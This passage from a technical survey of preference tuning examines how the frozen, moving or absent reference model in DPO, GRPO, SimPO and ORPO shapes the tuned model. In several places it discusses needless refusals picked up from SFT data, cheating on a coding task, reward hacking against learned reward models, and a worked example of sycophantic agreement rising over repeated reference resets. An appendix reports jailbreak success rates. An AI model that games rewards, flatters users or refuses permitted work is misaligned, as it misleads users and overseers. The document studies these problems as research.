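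A much larger case also suggests that an SFT reference already contains much of the final model's character, including unwanted traits. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared the results with the production models. The two sets scored very similarly on ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a coding task. The result surprised the researchers, who caution that other model families may differ. The comparison covers all later training at once, so it can't separate the effect of a penalty from that of rewards unrelated to these behaviours. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, lists negative emotion and confusion about dates among the traits of the SFT-only Gemini and reports that removing the offending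 examples from the SFT data often works poorly.

### Base against SFT on the same data

Few studies directly compare base and SFT references. The closest experiments skip SFT and run preference tuning on the base model. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) found that this brought little or no improvement in smaller models on any task, whereas additional SFT data helped steadily. On mathematics problems, the base model often gave a one-word answer even when prompted to show steps. A small amount of SFT taught it the format, and DPO could then improve the model without moving it far from the reference. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) similarly reports that DPO alone often fails to beat a large model trained with SFT.

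These results don't isolate the effect of the reference, because skipping SFT also changes the model that training starts from. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), which studies repetition and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in Llama 3.1 8B, has the same limitation. Its direct DPO runs use the base model as both starting point and reference, and its two-stage runs use the SFT checkpoint as both. A clean test would start every run from the same SFT model, train on the same comparisons and change only the frozen reference.

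The formula gives some idea of what such a test might find. Suppose the base model writes out its reasoning in 1% of answers and the SFT model does so in 90%. A policy that always writes out its reasoning, and otherwise keeps the reference's odds, has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the base model but only 0.1 from the SFT model. At β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.46 and 0.01. With a base reference, the reward has to favor everything SFT added, including format, politeness and refusals, for the model to keep it. Any of these that the reward ignores would move back toward ordinary web text at the optimum, even if training started from the SFT model. But the model might also recover some of the variety that SFT removed.

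### A stronger model as the reference

A developer might instead use a better model as the reference. Liu and colleagues tested this with DPO on two SFT models of about 7 billion parameters, one descended from Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, from Llama 2. They trained the models on UltraFeedback and evaluated them on AlpacaEval2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with its own. The score is the percentage of wins, corrected for answer length.

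The first experiments used each SFT model as its own reference, as is usual. Mistral scored 7.57 before tuning, 14.03 at β = 0.1 and 16.25 at β = 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at 0.005. Tulu 2 rose from 8.50 to 10.46 at β = 0.02, dropped to 7.86 at 0.01 and produced degenerate output at 0.005. For both models, the best penalty was weaker than the one in common use, but halving β from its best value lowered the score.

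Liu and colleagues also checked how often each model gave the better response in a pair the higher probability. The Mistral SFT model did so for only 44% of pairs, and tuning at β = 0.1 raised this to just under 50%. DPO's implicit reward ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but it was often too small to overcome the reference model's odds in favour of the worse response. With the weaker penalty at β = 0.01, the tuned model gave the better response the higher probability in about 60% of pairs, but its answers also became about 75% longer.

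They then replaced the reference with one of two stronger models and searched again for the best β.

| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral after tuning | Tulu 2 after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 7.57 or 8.50 | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

The Mistral reference greatly improved the Mistral model but left Tulu 2 below its starting score. With Llama 3 as the reference, Mistral did slightly worse than with its own SFT model, even though Llama 3 was by far the strongest of the three on this benchmark. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to be compatible with the model being trained, perhaps through a shared architecture or pretraining data. Mistral shares a base model with the Mistral reference, and Tulu 2 belongs to the same family as Llama 3. The reference and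 the trained model don't seem to need the same tokenizer, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 use different ones.

The way DPO uses its reference offers a possible reason. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, point out that the reference determines how much each training pair counts. DPO multiplies the update from a pair by the weight

$$\lambda = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}\right).$$

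The weight λ is 1/2 for every pair when the policy and the reference start out identical. When they differ, λ depends on where they disagree. At β = 1, λ is almost 1 for a pair if the reference's log-odds for the winner are 10 nats higher than the policy's, and almost 0 if they are 10 nats lower. Gaps this large arise easily because log-odds between whole responses add up over hundreds of tokens. Disagreements with a better-trained reference from the same family may identify pairs worth learning from. If the reference comes from an unrelated family, many disagreements may reflect habits of wording, which makes the weights close to arbitrary.

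With the Mistral reference, the best β for the Mistral model was 1, a hundred times larger than with its own SFT model as the reference. With β that high, the optimal policy stays close to the reference unless the reward differences are large. The tuned model scored 20.25, nearly matching the reference's 20.55, so part of the gain probably comes from imitating the reference. If so, the tuned model has also picked up behavior from the reference that no preference comparison covered. A developer could have got a slightly higher score by using the reference directly.

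The experiment is early evidence from only two small models and one benchmark scored by an AI judge. A score near 10% on 804 prompts has a sampling error of roughly one point, so Tulu 2's gain from 10.46 to 11.17 could easily be chance. The damage from mismatched references is less likely to be chance, since Tulu 2 produced degenerate output with the Mistral reference at every β of 0.1 or below.

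*sDPO* (2024) found a similar pattern on two other SFT models descended from Mistral. It compared three references: the SFT model itself, a 70-billion-parameter model called SOLAR, and a 7-billion-parameter Intel model already trained with DPO. The Intel model gave the best results. The paper credits that model's prior alignment, but the Intel model also descends from Mistral, whereas SOLAR descends from Llama 2, so compatibility explains the result equally well. The paper also warns that an outside reference may bring its own harms and biases, or may have trained on the test questions. It instead proposes building better references from the developer's own model in stages.

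### An already tuned model as a guide

The most compatible reference of all is a tuned version of the same model. Liu and colleagues tried this once, using their best DPO-tuned Mistral as the reference for a second run from the original SFT model. The score rose from 16.24 to 16.75. Pan and colleagues turned the idea into a method. They tune the SFT model with DPO or SimPO, freeze the result as a "guiding" reference, go back to the original SFT model and run DPO on the same data. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval2 scores:

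| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with DPO guide | SimPO | DPO with SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base plus SFT | 6.1 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 19.0 | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base plus SFT | 18.6 | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 31.2 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The second run improved every score, by 2.5 points on average. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, all but one result improved. Extra training doesn't explain the gain. When Pan and colleagues ran ordinary DPO for twice as long on the two Llama models, the models scored 11.0 and 35.2, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 in the guided runs.

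The optimum doesn't explain it either. If both runs reached their best policies for the same reward, with penalties β₁ and β₂, the final policy would be

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta_1}\, e^{r(y)/\beta_2}.$$

This target is what a single run from the SFT reference would reach with a β of 1/(1/β₁ + 1/β₂). For the first Llama model, the best values were 0.005 and 0.05, which combine to about 0.0045, so the target barely changes. The benefit must come from how training approaches the target. Pan and colleagues attribute it to the guide increasing the weight of pairs the first run learned well and reducing the weight of pairs it failed to learn.

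They tested this by splitting UltraFeedback in half and training a guide on each half. On the first half, ordinary DPO scored 11.6, compared with 13.9 using the guide trained on the same half and 12.9 using the guide trained on the other half. On the second half, ordinary DPO scored 13.9, compared with 14.1 using the same-half guide and 13.8 using the other-half guide. Guides did better on data they had already seen, but on the second half they made almost no difference.

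Under the combined formula, responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as under the SFT model, so a guide doesn't replace the original defaults and may even protect them. A pair that the first run failed to learn could be mislabelled, and then it makes sense to give it less weight. But it could also express a real preference that conflicts with the SFT model's habits. The guide would then make those habits harder to change, an effect that instruction-following scores wouldn't measure.

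### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

An earlier checkpoint is useful as a reference when later training has damaged one of the model's abilities. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, on a company's internal documents. The model learned the documents but became worse at following instructions. Mixing general chat data into the training reduced the damage, but no mixture prevented it completely.

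The researchers then used the original Qwen3-8B to repair the model. The damaged model generated answers to general chat prompts, and each token's reward was its log-probability under the original model minus its log-probability under the damaged one. Maximising this reward minimises the usual KL divergence, with the earlier checkpoint as the reference and no other reward. Thinking Machines notes that if code already has a KL penalty, implementing the method can take only a one-line change to swap the reference.

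| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after repair | 41% | 83% |

The repair recovered most of the lost ability and kept the new knowledge, even though it trained the model toward the original, which knew almost nothing about the company. The objective averages the divergence between the two models over a set of prompts, and here that set contained general chat and nothing about the documents. Training therefore pulled the model back toward its earlier behaviour on chat but put no direct pressure on what it knew about the company. Developers can thus choose a reference for one kind of prompt without accepting its behaviour on every other kind.

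Compatibility also mattered when the researchers prepared the chat data for the document training. Answers from Qwen3-8B itself preserved its chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. The experiment covers one model and one set of documents, but this kind of forgetting is common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) calls this use of an old checkpoint the "earlier teacher" and notes that the developers of GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, had to solve the same problem between stages of reinforcement learning. The method requires a checkpoint from before the forgetting, and on the prompts it covers, it would also restore any unwanted behavior that the later training had removed.

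## References that move during training

Every reference so far stays frozen throughout training. Some methods instead update the reference as the model learns, so the penalty limits how far the model has moved recently rather than in total. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They call the result TR-DPO, after the "trust region" in optimisation, the neighbourhood within which a single step may move.

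### Two ways to update the reference

TR-DPO starts like ordinary DPO, with two copies of the SFT model, one to train and one to serve as the reference. In the *soft update*, every training step ends by blending the parameters of the current model, θ, into those of the reference:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\, \theta + (1-\alpha)\, \theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

The current model's weight in each update, α, lies between 0 and 1, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. At α = 0.6, one of the main settings in the paper, the original SFT parameters make up 40% of the reference after one step, 16% after two and about 0.01% after ten. The *hard update* replaces the reference with a copy of the current model every τ steps.

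Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to fix a known fault of DPO. Minimizing the loss only requires widening the gap between the winner and the loser. In practice the probability of both often falls, and that probability shifts to texts that aren't in the data. As the gap widens, the weight λ that DPO gives each pair shrinks toward zero and the loss flattens, which makes the shift hard to reverse. A hard update makes the policy and reference identical again, which returns λ to 1/2 for every pair. With a fast soft update, the two never differ by much, so λ stays near 1/2 throughout training. Little then restrains the model except the learning rate and the length of training.

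A toy experiment supported this diagnosis. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a tiny recurrent network on three short sequences and then on a single preference pair, with 100 random seeds. DPO spread some probability to sequences outside the pair, while both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences.

### How well TR-DPO works

The main tests used Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback as the preference data. Besides DPO, they covered IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap, and KTO, which judges responses singly instead of in pairs. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval2 scores:

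| Starting model and method | Fixed reference | Soft, α = 0.8 | Hard, τ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base plus SFT, DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base plus SFT, IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base plus SFT, KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Instruct, KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

For the base model with SFT, the better update gained 9.5 points with DPO, 15.1 with IPO and 2.3 with KTO. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 5.4, 3.3 and 2.4. This evidence is early and probably overstates the method's benefit. The fixed-reference scores come from another paper's runs, and the table uses the settings that scored best for DPO and IPO among those tested on AlpacaEval2 itself. At α = 0.1 or 0.2, TR-DPO scored slightly below DPO.

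Results on Pythia, an older family of open models, were more mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared each method with its fixed-reference version on 500 prompts. On Reddit summaries at 6.9 billion parameters, TR-DPO with hard updates won 49.4% of comparisons and lost 41.0%, but with soft updates it won 40.0% and lost 47.8%. At 12 billion parameters, both versions lost slightly more often than they won. The hard updates came every 512 steps. Given the dataset and batch sizes, the reference was reset only once, about 60 steps before training ended, so the reset probably explains little of the difference on summaries. Updating too often also hurt performance on dialogue, where TR-DPO with a reset every 64 steps lost 51% of comparisons and won 30%.

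The more informative experiment compared the quality of models at equal distance from the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue at several values of β, measured each model's KL divergence from the SFT model, and had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Near the SFT model, fixed and moving references did equally well. Further away, the fixed-reference models deteriorated sooner, while the moving-reference models reached higher peak ratings. Quality can therefore depend on the path training takes as well as on the final distance from the SFT model.

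In an appendix, Gorbatovski and colleagues test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One automated attack succeeded every time against every model. The best single template from another attack succeeded on 97% of questions against DPO and on 98% to 99% against TR-DPO. They conclude that resistance to jailbreaks is a separate problem. But models trained with DPO's fixed reference already failed almost every time, so the test could not show whether a moving reference weakens safeguards.

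### Repeated resets in theory

The formula for the best policy, the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), shows what hard updates do in the ideal case. Suppose that the reward stays the same and every round of training reaches its optimum before the reset. Starting from π₀, the first two rounds give

$$\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{2r(y)/\beta}.$$

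Each further round contributes another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}.$$

Running k rounds with penalty β, and resetting the reference to the current policy after each, leads to exactly the policy that one round would reach from the original reference with a penalty of β/k. In the moon landing example at β = 1, the plain answer has a probability of 23% after one round, 45% after two, 94% after five and 99.96% after ten. Judging how strongly a model is tied to its original reference therefore requires knowing the number of resets as well as β.

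### Resets against a weaker penalty

If the equivalence held in practice, developers could lower β instead of resetting the reference model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived the equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and then tested it. They used a learned reward model to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger "gold" reward model to label the preference data and evaluate the results. Because the gold model stands in for the true reward, comparing its scores with the learned reward shows when the two diverge.

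They ran GRPO on Pythia 1B with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, and compared it with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. By step 1,200, roughly where the two should match according to the formula, the learned reward was similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β they tried did as well. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/2, β/3 and so on at the steps where resets would have occurred. In every round, this has the same optimum as resetting. It did better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

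| Win rate against reference summaries | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped GRPO in three of the four models and made no real difference in the fourth. TR-DPO hardly differed from DPO, which makes it less likely that TR-DPO's large gains on AlpacaEval2 carry over to other tasks.

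Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to the path that training takes. Some high-reward policies sit on a sharp peak, where a small change to the parameters makes the reward drop, and others sit on a plateau. Sharp peaks are suspicious because similar responses should be similarly good. Suppose the true rewards of two near-identical responses differ by at most 0.1, but the reward model scores them more than 2 apart. People would prefer the better one at most 52.5% of the time, but the reward model predicts more than 88%. The more often a policy produces such pairs, the less accurate the reward model is on that policy's outputs.

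Measurements during training fitted this explanation. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the parameters, spiked. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the reward model's error on the policy's outputs fell. The next round then started where the reward was more reliable, and the new reference kept the policy near that point. Lowering β gives the policy the same freedom to move but doesn't keep it there. Longer rounds generally worked better, as the theory predicts, but required more computation.

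The proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete, and it doesn't rule out a broad plateau where the reward model is wrong.

### Penalising steepness directly

If resets work by leading the policy to flat regions, one can aim for flatness without any reference. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the reward. To do this cheaply, they compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, compute the gradient again on the same responses, and use the difference to steer toward flatter ground. They call the method gradient regularisation. They compared it with the alternatives on general instructions, using Qwen 2.5 models and GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge:

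| Win rate | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here resets had no clear advantage over a fixed reference. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5B model, gradient regularisation beat the fixed-reference penalty in all three runs, while resets beat it in one. In that run, which had the most accurate reward model, resets also slightly beat gradient regularisation.

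On school mathematics problems with a rule-based reward, the 0.5B model reached 56.2% accuracy with gradient regularisation, 52.1% without any penalty and 44.2% with a KL penalty. With a small language model as the judge, which is much easier to fool, accuracy was 41.0%, 20.7% and 24.2% respectively. The researchers didn't tune either penalty for these problems, so a better β might have narrowed the gap.

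If the reference serves only as a safe zone, gradient regularisation does the same job without one, and apparently did it better in these tests. But gradient regularisation cannot replace a reference that serves as a default norm, meaning a model whose behaviour should continue. Its objective contains no such model, so it provides no basis for keeping one habit over another when both earn the same reward.

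### Resets in reasoning training

Resets have been used most extensively in training models to reason with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by GRPO directly from a base model, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. The run lasted 10,400 steps at β = 0.001, and the latest policy replaced the reference every 400 steps. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If each of the 26 rounds had reached its optimum, the result would match a single run with a β of about 0.00004 toward the original base model. Rounds of 400 steps probably don't reach their optimum, but the constraint toward the base model was certainly very weak by the end.

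R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly lowered performance. When the penalty is weak and the reference keeps changing, developers who care about a feature such as consistent language have to include it in the reward.

ProRL, a 2025 method for very long runs of reinforcement learning, resets the reference when the reward stops rising. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same technique in detail. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following in eight successive runs, with β = 0.0001. When training became unstable and validation scores fell at the end of the first run, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's memory of past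 gradients. They continued with the same settings, and the scores rose again. Because they reset both at once, and later runs also changed the data, the rewards and the number of samples, the results don't show how much of the overall improvement came from resetting the reference.

NVIDIA's explanation is that the KL term grows as the model moves away from the reference and eventually dominates the loss, which limits further learning. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the same explanation to ProRL and dispute it, arguing that if it were right, using a smaller β from the start should work equally well. Their evidence against it comes from summarisation with a learned reward, though, so the explanation could still hold for mathematics problems with a reliable check.

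*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically refreshes the reference while rewarding the model for shorter reasoning. Under this reward, a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. Refreshing the reference keeps each update small without tying the model to its original, longer style.

### Rounds of preference tuning

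Preference tuning often runs in rounds. The current model generates responses, people or a reward model compare them, and the next round of training starts from that model and uses it as the reference. Unlike a plain reset of the reference, each round also adds new comparisons of the kind of text the model now writes.

Fresh data don't prevent errors from accumulating. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B. A reward model compared the new responses after each round, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser in a random share of pairs to imitate mistakes by labellers. These are the win rates against the SFT model:

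| Pairs swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

With clean labels, the model improved in every round. With 10% of labels wrong, it peaked in the second round and got worse in the third. That drop was larger on prompts from a different dataset, from 57.4% to 51.1%. When most labels were wrong, each round moved the model further in the wrong direction. Fu and Xue attribute this to the reference, which carries one round's mistakes into the next round's starting point.

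One remedy for mistaken preference labels is to build each new reference as a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far, including the SFT model. With 10% of labels wrong, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%, while a simple average reached 63.7%. Averaging partly reverses the reference's movement away from the SFT model, but the weights that determine by how much come from the same noisy preferences. A DPO variant that instead corrects the loss for mistaken labels scored 65.9%.

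*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly found that pooling the preference data from all rounds and restarting the policy from the SFT model each time gave better policies than continuing from the last one. Policies that continued lost variety, and in the third and fourth rounds their average true reward never rose above zero. The comparison varied the starting model, so it is only indirect evidence about references, but it suggests that retraining on old comparisons works better than keeping the weights already trained on them.

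### What a moving reference preserves

A moving reference limits the speed of change but not its total. Suppose the SFT model goes along with a user's mistaken claim in 10% of answers and corrects it in the other 90%. A slightly flawed reward model scores agreement 0.05 higher, and β is 0.1. Each round then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. With a fixed reference, the share of agreeing answers settles at 15%, however long training lasts. With a reset after each round, it keeps rising:

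| Rounds | Answers that agree | KL from the previous model | KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.031 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.008 | 1.96 |

No single round looks alarming, and the last looks the safest. The ten divergences sum to only 0.21 nats, but the final model is 1.96 nats from the first because KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the current reference would miss the reversal.

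Exact ties are an exception in theory, since no round changes the odds between tied responses, but this can fail in practice. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, one Qwen model exaggerated those odds for thousands of steps before the fixed reference pulled it back. Resetting the reference at the height of the exaggeration would have made the exaggerated odds the new default, and nothing would have pulled the model back to the original ones.

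Gorbatovski and colleagues reply that leaving the SFT model is "not inherently bad" and is welcome if it improves the metrics. This reply has considerable merit, because an SFT model has no special authority and some of its defaults are accidents, like the refusals that models pick up from old chat logs. General ability also held steady in their tests. On a broad set of knowledge and reasoning questions, Llama 3 scored 71.2 with ordinary DPO and 71.1 and 71.3 with the two versions of TR-DPO. But the reply does not address the behaviours that nobody measures, which is where the reference matters most.

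Whether the reply succeeds, and how far, also depends on the purpose of the penalty. If the reference marks a safe zone, it can reasonably move once new comparisons have made the reward reliable in the new region. If it is a prior belief, the conclusion drawn from earlier evidence is a proper starting point for new evidence, but resetting the reference and training again on the same reward counts the same evidence twice. If it is a default norm, a reset replaces the norm with whatever the model happens to do at that moment.

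A developer who wants to reset the reference but still limit drift from the original model could keep a second penalty, with weight β₀, toward that original. If two responses differ in reward by g, the same algebra shows that their log-odds can then shift by at most g/β₀ from the original, however many times the reference is reset. In the example, β₀ = 0.05 would cap agreement at about 23%. The developer would still have to choose which model to use as the permanent original.

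## Training without a reference model

A developer can also train without a reference model, which saves computation, but the effect differs between DPO and reinforcement learning. Removing the reference from the DPO loss leaves a penalty that pulls the model toward a uniform distribution over responses, so that distribution becomes the default. In reinforcement learning, setting β to zero removes the penalty, so only the training process itself can keep the model near its old behaviour.

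### Removing the reference from DPO

DPO's implicit reward is β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Without the reference, it becomes β log π_θ(y|x), and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\right].$$

Liu and colleagues proved that minimising this loss is equivalent to solving

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y).$$

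H is the entropy of the policy, which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. Rewarding entropy is the same as using a uniform reference. If there are N possible responses, the uniform distribution u gives each a probability of 1/N, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, u) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log\big(N\pi(y)\big) = \log N - H(\pi).$$

The two objectives differ only by the constant β log N. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β), and the SFT model's probabilities no longer appear in it.

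Suppose β is 1 and people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1. DPO multiplies the SFT model's odds of A over B by about 2.7, whereas the loss without a reference makes the odds about 2.7 to 1, whatever they were before. If people are evenly split, DPO keeps the SFT model's odds, and the loss without a reference makes the two responses equally likely.

A language model that fully optimized the entropy objective would produce mostly gibberish unless fluent answers scored far higher. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, uniformly random text has an entropy of about 11.5 nats per token. If fluent text has about 1.5, a policy that writes fluent 100-token answers has 1,000 nats less entropy than one that writes random text of the same length. At β = 0.1, fluent answers would have to score about 100 points above gibberish to offset this difference. In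 practice, the loss covers only the responses in the dataset, and training starts from a fluent model and stops long before it reaches the optimum. The starting model therefore keeps the text readable, even though it is not in the loss.

Liu and colleagues compared the two losses on their Mistral SFT model, using the best β for each. They also tried a reference that ignores the prompt and uses the SFT model's probability of the response on its own.

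| Training | Best β | AlpacaEval2 score | Pairs ranked correctly | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference that ignores the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

The model trained without a reference gave the better response the higher probability more often than the DPO model did, but it scored lower and its answers were about twice as long. The very large β helps explain the high ranking accuracy. At β = 100, the policy only has to make the better response 1.01 times as likely as the worse one to match a 73% preference, so training mostly corrects pairs that are in the wrong order and changes them little after that.

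The extra length seems to come from the token that ends a response. The model trained without a reference gave this token more extreme probabilities than the DPO model did, but those probabilities differed less between good and bad responses. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference helps stabilise the model's behaviour. The comparison covers one 7-billion-parameter model and one AI judge. The difference in length is much clearer than the 3.4-point gap, which is only about twice the sampling error.

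### What SimPO and ORPO use instead

Methods without a reference usually add something to replace it. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, averages the log-probability over the tokens of a response and requires the winner to lead by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a_\theta(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}.$$

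Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, so a_θ(y) is its average log-probability per token. Averaging corrects for length. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so a long preferred response starts with a much lower total than a short rejected one, and training on totals inflates the probability of long texts to make up the difference. DPO partly avoids this because its loss subtracts the reference's log-probability, which also falls with length.

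The margin replaces the reference's log-odds, which in DPO set a different threshold for the policy's log-odds on each pair. SimPO uses the same threshold for every pair. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a margin γ of 0.5 to 1.5. For a 200-token response, dividing a β of 2 by the length gives 0.01, the same as the best β for DPO in the table above. With the same β and γ = 1, the winner's average log-probability must be 0.5 nats per token higher than the loser's to reach the threshold, or 100 nats over the whole response. A mild preference can therefore lead to a very large change in SimPO too.

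ORPO merges preference tuning with supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, observed that when they trained a small model only on preferred responses, the probability of the rejected ones rose as well. Their loss adds a second term to the usual SFT loss on the winner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y_w) + \lambda \log \sigma\big(o(y_w) - o(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad o(y) = \log \frac{P_\theta(y)}{1-P_\theta(y)}.$$

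P_θ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, o is the log-odds of giving that response, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. Hong and colleagues kept λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the SFT term keeps the model close to the preferred responses in the dataset. A model trained with ORPO therefore gets its default behavior partly from whoever wrote those responses. In UltraFeedback, other language models wrote the responses and GPT-4 scored them.

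Meng and colleagues compared the methods on four starting models. These are length-corrected AlpacaEval2 scores, and the last two rows remove one part of SimPO at a time:

| Method | Mistral 7B, base plus SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B, base plus SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
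| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO, γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 | – | – |
| SimPO, no averaging | 11.9 | 19.1 | – | – |

SimPO's advantage depends heavily on the averaging. Without it, SimPO did worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive text.

SimPO's divergence from the starting model also stayed fairly small. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the resilience of language models, but warn that the method could still lead to reward hacking. SimPO cut training time by about 20% and memory use by 10% compared with ordinary DPO, though DPO can avoid the extra memory use by computing the reference model's probabilities before training starts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists greater freedom to collapse or drift as SimPO's main drawback.

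*MDPO* (2025), which builds on SimPO for mathematics, calls it one of the most popular methods of preference optimisation. SimPO's advantage over DPO has not held up as well. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave every method the same SFT stage and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. After this tuning, the methods did about as well as DPO or worse. ORPO also improved with a separate SFT stage and a scaling parameter, both of which the original method had left out. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's published model, which scored 14.7, beat a DPO model trained at β = 0.1 but not one trained at β = 0.01, which scored 16.25. On instruction-following benchmarks, a reference is neither clearly necessary nor clearly harmful. These benchmarks don't measure which of the SFT model's other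 behaviours remain after preference tuning.

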